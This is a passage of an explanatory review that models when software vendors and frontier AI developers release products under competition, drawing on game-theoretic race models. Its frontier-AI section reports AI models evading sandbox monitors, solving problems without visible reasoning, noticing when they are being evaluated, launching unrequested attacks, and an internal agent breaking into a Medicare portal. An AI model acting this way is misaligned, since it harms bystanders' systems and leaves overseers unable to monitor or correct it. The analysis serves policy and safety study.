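If faults rose by 30 percent along with the warnings, however, a developer with the detection rate from the earlier examples, 0.06, would need about 4.4 more units of testing to release with the same number of faults as before. He et al. identify quality assurance as a major bottleneck for the projects that adopted Cursor early. Faster coding can therefore make an undertested release more likely even if the vendor has no rival, because the old testing schedule is now too short.

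### A race between laboratories

None of the research on haste compares teams that had rivals with teams that didn't. Such a comparison requires a field where outsiders can measure quality on a common scale and identify the projects that face competition. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies one such field, structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on objective measures such as resolution, the level of detail in the experimental data. The first team to publish receives more credit than the second. Teams usually can't see one another's progress, so the race resembles the silent game described earlier.

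Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts known in advance, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They call this prediction the structure's potential. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

High-potential protein structures, the ones that mattered most to other scientists, were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race between teams. Researchers finished them about two and a half months sooner than low-potential ones, which typically took 1.8 years, but they worked less carefully, and the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

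But important proteins might also be harder to work on. When Hill and Stein allowed for the size of each protein, a rough guide to its difficulty, the gap in quality shrank by only about a tenth. They also compared ordinary laboratories with structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that map many proteins and publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. If difficulty explained the results, these groups should have shown the same pattern. Instead they spent slightly longer on high-potential structures, and the quality of their work fell much less. Using these groups as a baseline, Hill and Stein estimated that competition shortened work on high-potential structures by over four months and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

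Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that almost certainly nobody was. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. In a wider survey with 8,237 responses, scientists in every field studied expected to finish sooner if they had a rival.

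The biologists who imagined a rival planned to cut their time by about a third, but their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4 percent lower. Perhaps they would have done each check less thoroughly, or were reluctant to admit that they would skip any. Or perhaps most of the time they planned to save had little to do with quality, as in the numerical release game, where a rival mainly removed time that the vendor would have spent waiting.

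The evidence on time is also weaker because the difference in time was no longer statistically significant when Hill and Stein compared only projects by the same researcher. In that comparison, the gap in quality remained at about half a standard deviation.

Later teams closed about three-quarters of the quality gap with new versions of the same protein structures, but they usually had to repeat the experiment from the start. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Most software faults are cheaper to repair. A flaw in a program's basic design is a closer parallel, because the vendor may be able to fix it only by rebuilding much of the product.

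Researchers may also hurry more than the rewards justify. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. iSchools, an association of information schools, reports that the beaten teams were nearly 20 percent less likely to publish in a top journal. It also describes a survey of 877 structural biologists, who put the chance of being beaten at 27 percent on average and greatly overestimated both that chance and how much being beaten would hurt them.

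A vendor could make the same mistake about its delay cost and, as the linear example showed, might lose too little money to notice.

### Other reasons for an undertested release

Vendors can release too early for reasons unrelated to competition, and the best-supported of these is over-optimism. Kuutila and colleagues conclude that time pressure usually begins with errors in cost estimation, and they cite research in which 60 to 80 percent of software projects ran late. A team that underestimates the work will reach its planned release date with testing unfinished, even if it has no competitors.

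Over-optimistic estimates do most harm when the deadline is fixed. The team then has to cut something instead of releasing late, as it would if the date could move. Testing is an easy choice because much of it comes last.

A listed company that expects to lose 5 percent of its value by announcing a delay has a reason to release on time, even if its customers would wait. This pressure from investors isn't fully separate from competition, because the competitiveness of the industry helped to predict how share prices changed in Hendricks and Singhal's sample. Investors may fear a delay partly because of what rivals will do with the extra time.

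A vendor may also misjudge how many faults are left. In the replayed testing record from the first section, the formula gave a release time that was too early, even though the calculation included no competitor.

Finally, vendors may test too little because other people bear much of the cost of failures. *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024) describes proposals to make vendors pay the costs that users face when they install patches. These proposals show that researchers consider weak liability a problem, but they don't measure its effect on release dates. In Jo's browser data, vendors patched about 50 days sooner when a flaw became public on schedule, which hints that they respond to outside pressure. However, a quick patch can itself lead to early disclosure, which may explain some of the difference.

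Each explanation would leave a different pattern in good data.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Competition | The same vendor tests less when a product has closer rivals |
| Over-optimism | Teams without rivals underestimate testing time just as badly |
| Fixed deadlines | Products with immovable dates have more faults, even without rivals |
| Investor demands | Listed vendors release sooner than private ones with the same rivals |
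| Poor measurement | Products contain more faults at release than their vendors believed |
| Weak liability | Vendors leave more of the faults that mainly harm other people |

The software studies can't separate these patterns. Arora and colleagues measured the effect of other vendors, but only on repairs after release. The studies of time pressure measured quality, but the pressure could have come from a rival, a bad estimate or an investor. Hill and Stein come closest to separating the patterns, because their survey changed only what people believed about a rival, not funding, deadlines or liability. Their evidence makes it likely that a race can shorten work and lower its quality. It is reasonable to infer that a race has the same effect on software vendors' testing before release, but over-optimism alone could produce many of the same undertested products.

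## Which assumptions of the software models hold for frontier AI?

Researchers built the release models for ordinary programs. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, also have to decide when to stop testing and release. But several assumptions that are reasonable for a database or a browser fit an AI model badly, and the best release date changes when those assumptions fail.

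### Testing steadily uses up the faults

In the base model, a program starts with some number of faults, *a*, and testing finds each remaining fault at a constant rate, *b*. Training sets the numbers, called weights, that determine an AI model's behaviour, so the model has no faulty lines of code for a programmer to correct. The nearest thing to a fault is a type of situation in which the model does something its developer did not intend. Testers look for these situations by giving the model tasks and examining its actions and written reasoning.

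The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, finds that AI systems are getting harder to monitor. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

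凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is of little use when the model can do hard tasks without writing any.

AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards off, and the figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex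 actions.

These tests don't give a value for b, because they measured how often a monitor catches a model, not how many faults testers find in a week. But testers rely on much of the same evidence as monitors, so b is probably lower than it would be for a model that was easier to read. In the linear example from earlier, where delay costs the developer 4 per unit of time, a lower b has these effects:

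| Detection rate, b | Best release time | Expected faults remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 38.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.03 | 54.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.015 | 62.4 | 13.3 |
| 0.01 | 53.1 | 20.0 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 34.0 |

As long as the program is worth testing, the number of faults at release doubles each time the detection rate b halves. As b falls, the developer at first tests for longer to make up for slower detection, which delays the release. Once b falls below about 0.016, testing finds so few faults for its cost that the developer starts to cut it, and eventually skips it.

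Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, writes that models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. In the formula, the second trend can outweigh the first. If a program starts with 17 faults instead of 34 but b falls from 0.06 to 0.03, the developer releases at time 31.2 instead of 38.7, and users get twice as many faults. New models are also not always safer. In simulations described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

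A harder problem is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. A database fault exists whether or not anyone looks for it, but 凤凰网 reports that models sometimes behave differently when monitored. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

Suppose that half of the 34 faults never appear in tests. The discovery curve then flattens towards 17, and the developer releases at 27.2, with about 20 faults left instead of 3.3. Testing for longer in the same way would not reveal the hidden 17, so the developer would need a better test. Not releasing at all might also be a better choice, but the formula doesn't include that option.

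### The developer pays for failures

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. After failing to reach non-public data at one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed an address that Services Australia, a government agency, keeps for public tip-offs. Staff there noticed the email a day and a half later.

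The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Both the Australian government and OpenAI had to deal with the consequences. Services Australia had to confirm the flaw, investigate overnight and secure its systems, and the government set up a task force and a review. OpenAI had to investigate too, and to deal with the damage to its reputation. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company's chief strategy officer apologised to members of parliament and described new internal controls.

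Nobody can calculate from this what share of the harm OpenAI paid for. But Services Australia was a bystander, so it could not respond by paying less for the product, as a customer could. The law may not make OpenAI pay for the harm either. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an offence such as unauthorised access to data requires intent or knowledge, which an AI agent can't legally have. A prosecutor would have to attribute that intent or knowledge to the company, which is very difficult when the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

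The delay in discovery also matters, because a developer pays nothing for a failure that nobody traces to it. If only half of field failures are traced in the linear example, the developer's expected cost per failure falls from 30 to 15. Its best release date then moves from 38.7 to 23.4, leaving 8.3 faults instead of 3.3.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a proposed Australian regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that breach safety rules or fail to report incidents quickly. The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider criminal law reforms, and one suggested reform is a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Such rules would favour later release because they would raise both the cost of a failure and the chance that the developer bears it.

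### Risk begins at release

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an unreleased system running inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards of a public model. The software models don't account for such an event because they include the developer's costs from failures only after the release date.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as already emerging during development. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off, and Anthropic's models were running without the safety monitoring used on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that models inside the companies "haven't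 necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing".

Keeping a model in the laboratory does not keep outsiders safe if testing itself can harm them. In the earlier example, where each field failure cost others 30 and each unit of delay cost users 2, the socially optimal release time was 46.2. If each unit of testing also costs outsiders 3, the optimum falls to 40.3. This is a poor argument for early release, because the developer could instead reduce the harm to outsiders by making its tests more secure.

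Secure tests can be less informative. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that a developer could prevent such hacks by disconnecting the computer from the internet. But AISI had given agents internet access in its own tests so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real people and systems. The institute paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work only after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

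Internal use also makes competitive pressure harder to observe. A company in a hurry could use a new model in its own research months before releasing it. The release date would then look unhurried, even if the company had rushed to start internal use, which is when the risk began.

### The developer can repair what it has released

Many frontier models run only on computers that the developer controls. The developer can therefore change or withdraw such a model for everyone at once, without relying on users to install a patch.

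Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. The developers can't recall or change those copies. They can publish a corrected version, but someone who uses the original to attack others has no reason to switch. By contrast, people who ignore an ordinary software patch mainly endanger themselves.

In the earlier patching example, cheap repairs brought the best release time forward from 38.7 to 11.9. A developer could therefore reasonably host a model well before publishing its weights, by which time users of the hosted version would have exposed some of its faults.

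Even a hosted model can cause harm that its developer cannot repair. If an attacker uses the model to find a flaw in a bank's software, the bank has to fix the flaw itself. People can already use AI to find such flaws. Information Age reported that several Australian government websites went offline for urgent patching in October 2026 after security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

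### Delay is costly

A frontier developer has reason to fear delay because rivals catch up quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* that Google's model had taken first place on its index on 28 October. By 18 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places.

Downloadable models are some months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a wider gap for cybersecurity.

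These figures measure ability, not revenue, so they can't be used directly as a delay cost. A company may keep its customers after losing first place on an index. A short lead also may not make hurrying more worthwhile. If rivals will soon catch up anyway, the developer can lose only a few weeks of extra profit by waiting.

A short lead over rivals can favour a later release than a long one. Suppose that in the linear example delay costs 4 per unit of time, but only until rivals catch up. If they catch up at time 60, the developer should still release at 38.7. If they catch up before about 49, it should give up the lead and test until 65.5, the date it would choose if delay cost nothing.

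This reasoning fails if one lead helps a company gain the next. Developers already use AI to speed up AI research, so a company that falls behind for a few weeks might lose more than those weeks of sales. In that case, the cost of delay keeps growing after rivals catch up, and companies are again under pressure to hurry.

### A game that sets the release window

A developer can also release a model to different people at different times. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues study this choice for models that can find security flaws. They model it as a game between an AI laboratory, a defender who maintains software, and an adversary who attacks it. The laboratory moves first and can release the model to both sides at once, withhold it from both, or give it to the defender W rounds before the adversary gets it.

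The other two then race over each flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then gradually install the patch over nine rounds. The adversary only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack. It can also study a shipped patch to identify the flaw it fixes. Each side attempts one step per round, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it has.

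Landolt and colleagues could not observe these chances directly, so they asked five simulated experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, to estimate them from published test results. The estimated chance of writing an exploit in each round was 0.14 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.26 with its successor, Claude Mythos Preview.

Early access helps the defender ship a patch before the adversary has an exploit. If both sides have Mythos Preview and work on a single flaw, the adversary needs a calculated average of about 7 rounds to develop an exploit, while the defender needs about 10 to ship a patch. If the adversary has only Opus 4.6, it needs about 12 rounds, so the defender usually ships first. Giving both sides better models doesn't have this effect. In the game, moving both from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left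 the defender only slightly better off.

The laboratory chooses W to maximise

U = u − c·W,

where u is the defender's welfare and c is the cost to the laboratory of each round in which it keeps the model from general release. This is the delay cost, d, of the earlier models under another name, and it stands for the sales and market position that the laboratory gives up. Landolt and colleagues had no public data from which to measure it. They tried values from 0 to 0.5 and used 0.05 for their main result, where an attack on completely unpatched software does damage of 1 per round.

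With two flaws to fix, the best window before public release was 24 rounds. Compared with immediate public release, it lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and raised the defender's welfare by 3.48, at a delay cost of 1.2. This result assumes that the laboratory treats the defender's losses as its own. If it counted less than about a third of them, it would prefer immediate public release to the 24-round window. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory's private choice can be worse for society than the best option.

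A round is a turn in the game, which Landolt and colleagues equate with seven days because organisations take about 63 days on average to fix a software flaw and the game spreads installation over nine rounds. That would make the window about 168 days. But they call the conversion approximate and have not checked it against a real release, so the result supports early access for defenders more strongly than it supports any particular number of days.

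The result was tested by varying the estimated chances of success at random, 150 times for each of four changes of model. Early access was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of draws. However, the draws used only one flaw, and the median window for the change from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was 12 rounds, half the main result. Early access also remained best across the range of delay costs examined, but the window shortened as the cost rose.

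The game leaves out rival laboratories, which could end the defender's head start by releasing an equally capable model. Downloadable models could do the same. If they are three months behind the frontier, attackers would have a comparable model well before the 168 days were over. If they are six or seven months behind, as Epoch AI estimates for cybersecurity, the 168 days would end shortly before attackers had one.

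Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview before its public release, and Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. Early access can let a developer facing competition start using a model's abilities for defence without waiting for its general release or hurrying it.

### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption | Ordinary software | Frontier AI | Effect on the release date |
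|---|---|---|---|
| Testing steadily uses up the faults | Roughly true, though the last faults may be harder to find | Doubtful, because models are harder to monitor and may recognise tests | Later at first, then earlier if testing finds too little |
| The developer pays for failures | Partly true | Partly true, but bystanders also pay and some failures may go untraced | Earlier than the social optimum if others bear enough of the harm |
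| Risk begins at release | Mostly true | False, because internal use can harm outsiders | Unclear, because waiting no longer prevents all harm |
| The developer can repair what it has released | True where users install patches | True for hosted models, false for copies of downloadable weights | Earlier for hosted models, later for downloadable ones |
| Delay is costly | Often true, but firms rarely measure it | Probably true, but the amount is unknown | Earlier if a lead lasts or builds on itself, otherwise possibly little change |

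## How do models of AI races differ from software release games?

In the software release games, a vendor can benefit from its rival's failure because the market stays open. In models of AI races, developers instead face a shared hazard, the risk of a disaster that would destroy every developer's profits, whoever caused it.

A small change to the earlier numerical example shows how much this matters. When Saito and Dohi's two vendors could see each other's releases, vendor 1 released just before time 92. In the changed example, a failed first release closes the market to both vendors. The second vendor can then never earn anything, so each wants to release first as soon as a release would make any profit. The calculated release time for vendor 1 is now just before time 6, with about 24 of its 34 faults still in the program. Its expected profit falls from about 2,940 to about 350.

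But a shared hazard also gives rivals a common interest in avoiding disaster. The models differ mainly on whether competing firms can act on that interest.

### Trading safety for speed

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

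A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both choose the same s, and each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε wins more often, by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s·e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

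s·e/μ = 1/2, or s = μ/(2e).

If both teams know both capabilities, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the weaker team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, which is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the weaker team a reason to overtake. In a close race Δ is small, so the leader chooses very little safety.

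In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses s = x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams with e = 1, calculated from these formulas.

| Importance of capability, μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
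| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because some teams learn that they have a reason to cut corners. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, since it would probably have lost anyway. Once weak teams do this, the scores move closer together, and a stronger team gains more from a small cut in its own safety. A team that learns it is far ahead can be more careful, but only up to full safety.

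These results depend heavily on enmity (e). With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, teams that know neither capability choose full safety. The risk is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if both capabilities are public, so sharing private information makes the race safer in this case. Setting e = 1 is a strong assumption, because few companies would regard a competitor's successful product as no better than a catastrophe.

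In this model, each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do. The Anh Han and colleagues later developed an evolutionary model of an AI race, in which developers copy strategies that have worked well for others. Subsequent race experiments build on this evolutionary model.

### Why firms might race at a loss

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the threat of a disaster, however large, won't make firms wait if they would all bear the loss equally. A firm that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system will suffer the disaster whether or not it deploys one too, so the loss doesn't affect its decision.

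A much simpler game than Tan's shows when this works. Two firms compete for a prize of 100. If either deploys now, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster in which each loses D. If both deploy now, each has an even chance of winning the prize. If both wait for more safety research, each still has an even chance of winning, but the chance of disaster is only 5 percent.

| | Rival deploys now | Rival waits |
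|---|---|---|
| Firm deploys now | 40 − 0.2D | 80 − 0.2D |
| Firm waits | −0.2D | 47.5 − 0.05D |

If the rival deploys now, the firm does 40 better by deploying too than by waiting, however large D is. With D = 1,000, it expects to lose 160 by deploying and 200 by waiting, so it deploys even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". The region grows with D, because a greater disaster lowers the expected payoff from deploying without making firms any less willing to deploy.

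The result is different in the right-hand column, where the rival waits. The firm then also prefers to wait once D is above about 217, because its restraint now lowers the chance of disaster. With D = 1,000, it loses 2.5 by waiting and 120 by deploying. Both firms racing and both firms waiting are then equilibria. Tan cites a similar result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that firms can sustain cooperation when the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes firms before a race begins, while a firm already in a race has to assume that its rival will continue.

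The harm from a disaster cancels out only if the firm's restraint would not change what its rival does. Tan assumes that it would not, and that the winner gets almost all of the prize. The assumption about the rival may be right for some races, but it can't be proved mathematically.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models firms that race at a loss. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of winning is negative, but the firms keep racing. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a disaster would affect them anyway, "so, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

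But in their model, restraint can also spread. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, UChicago Harris reports, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on the number of firms. With few competitors, a firm may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to lower the risk.

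### How far firms go before they stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models two firms that advance their technology at the same constant speed until they choose to stop. A firm that stops cannot restart, but it keeps earning from what it has already built. The risk of a disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology and exists only while that firm is still advancing. A disaster reduces both firms' profits to zero.

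Each additional moment of progress raises a firm's future profits by some percentage but also carries some probability of losing all of them. If its rival has stopped, the firm should continue while the percentage gain is larger than the probability of loss.

In one of the paper's examples, the prize grows at a rate of 0.3 as a firm's technology advances, and the firm also wins a larger share of it by pulling ahead of its rival. When the two firms are level, this second effect adds 0.5. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The table lists three possible stopping points and the chance of disaster at each, calculated from the same figures.

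| Stopping point | Technology level | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the two firms together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lowest that any equilibrium allows | 1.9 | 44% |
| Highest that any equilibrium allows | 3.5 | 78% |

The firms do best together by stopping when the hazard reaches 0.3, since neither can gain market share if both advance equally. But each expects a gain of 0.8 because it treats its rival's technology as fixed. The highest stopping point is where the hazard reaches 0.8, and the lowest is where a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at the starting point. For these figures, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which both firms advance to the highest point. Competition can therefore push firms well past the point they would choose together, even when each can see exactly what the other does.

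The firms do stop at the highest point, though. Each knows that its rival will see it stop and will then prefer to stop too, because continuing alone is no longer worth the risk. Visibility had the opposite effect in Fudenberg and Tirole's model of technology adoption, where it brought the first release forward.

### Stopping when a rival cannot see it

If news of a stop takes time to arrive, the firm that stops first is at a disadvantage. Its rival keeps advancing, takes more of the first firm's profits and may cause a disaster before learning that it could safely stop.

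Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a constant hazard of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1. Profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with a firm's own progress and shrink at 0.25 with its rival's. Taking a year as the unit of time, each firm's future profits are worth 10 times its current annual profit if both firms stop now, and 1.18 times if both race forever. If one firm stops while its rival never does, the future profits of the firm that stops are worth 0.74 times its current annual profit.

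Racing forever can be an equilibrium if news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average, though there are also equilibria in which both firms stop. With faster news, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. Fifteen years is surprisingly long, given that racing causes a disaster after one year on average. With that delay, the rival has only about a 6 percent chance of hearing the news before a disaster. But stopping together is worth so much more than racing that even this small chance makes it worthwhile to stop first.

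Even when news travels fast enough to rule out an endless race, each firm would rather stop second. This is a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides lose by holding out but the last to give up wins a prize. The prize here is the extra lead a firm gains before it learns that its rival has stopped. If news takes a tenth of a year to arrive on average, the firm that stops first gets about 8.9 times its current profit, and the one that waits for confirmation gets about 9.5 times. But until one of them stops, each firm loses about 7.5 times its current profit per year, so a prize of 0.6 times current profit can't justify holding out for long. As news gets faster, the prize shrinks and the firms stop sooner.

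This assumes that both firms are known to be rational. If a firm fears that its rival would never stop, faster news can make cooperation harder. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news takes longer than about 2.3 years on average, the firms can agree to stop at the same moment, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less time than that, a firm is willing to stop first because it gains enough from a quick response.

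Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information therefore doesn't apply to every kind of monitoring. In their model, teams learn who is ahead before making their only choice. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn that a rival has stopped and can respond. A monitor that reported every firm's capability might have both effects.

### Keeping pace with safety

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a paper from the same month, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would do this without government intervention.

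Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Let D now stand for the distance between the more advanced firm's capability and this threshold. The hazard is

λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0,

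λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0.

Crossing the threshold can therefore create a sudden risk, λ₀. The second part, φ(D), starts at zero and may grow with distance, but never at an increasing rate. Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, the danger continues during a pause, until safety catches up. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently.

A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns e^(αA − βB), where α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance by the same amount. The two outcomes to compare are racing forever and pacing. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other at the threshold advance only as fast as the threshold does.

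The derivation is simplest when the hazard is constant above the threshold. Each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) when both race than when both pace. If the hazard is lower than this difference in growth rates, racing is more profitable than pacing. A firm that races gets at least the payoff it would get if both raced, whatever its rival does, so the firms can't sustain pacing.

Now suppose the rival will race in any case. A firm that races instead of pacing raises the growth of its own profit by (1 − g)α, because the rival progresses either way. If the hazard is higher than this, a firm on the threshold that is slightly ahead does better by pacing for a while, even though its rival is catching up, so racing at every opportunity is no longer an equilibrium.

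Between these two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can make that happen alone. In one example from the paper, a leader on the threshold slows down while a rival that always races catches up. The leader's future profits are then worth 0.3396 times its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start, a small difference but enough to keep the firms racing.

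The next table shows how the cutoffs move when α = 2 and β = 1.

| Speed of safety progress, g | Racing only below a hazard of | Racing ruled out above a hazard of | Result at a hazard of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Racing only |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Both possible |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing ruled out |

Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms that pace give up less growth. A higher hazard also favours pacing, so a greater danger can stop a race, unlike in Tan's model. If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, more patient firms are more willing to pace because they give more weight to the greater danger later in the race. Fudenberg and Koh convert a changing hazard into a single effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. The same two cutoffs then apply.

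Pacing also has to start early. Suppose that g is 0.5, the constant hazard is 0.9, and the discount rate is 3, which is the rate in the paper's example. By calculation, two level firms will wait for safety to catch up only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold. Racing takes them that far in about an eighth of a unit of time. If they are further above it, they would rather accept the danger than pause for so long.

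The model also requires that when both firms race, their profits grow more slowly than the discount rate, since their value would otherwise be infinite. Under this restriction, with a discount rate of 10 percent a year and g = 0.5, a constant hazard of 5 percent a year would always be enough to make pacing possible. The restriction matters for AI because firms that expect several years of much faster growth would probably pace only if the danger were greater.

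### Hidden capabilities

Companies can develop models internally long before outsiders see them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival can't see the capability until it is deployed. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces therefore builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can respond, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

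Firms can't sustain pacing at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and they can sustain it at every lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the two, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough. With g = 0.5 and the same profits and discount rate as above, the longest lag that allows pacing works out to about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, and about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. A greater hazard therefore partly offsets slower detection. But mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so seeing a rival's progress makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

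This version assumes that an AI model creates neither profit nor risk until its developer deploys it. The Medicare breach is a counterexample, since an unreleased agent caused it. If internal models are dangerous, a secret race puts the firm that starts it at risk sooner, which makes cheating less attractive. But if they also speed up the firm's research, its hidden lead could grow faster than this version allows. Which effect is larger probably depends on the company and how it uses its AI models.

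### How much of the hurry comes from the contest?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan tries to measure the different incentives to race. In the model, three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Waiting lets safety research accumulate, which lowers the hazard at later levels of capability.

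A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month removes enough hazard. For a racing laboratory, the amount it requires is

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π,

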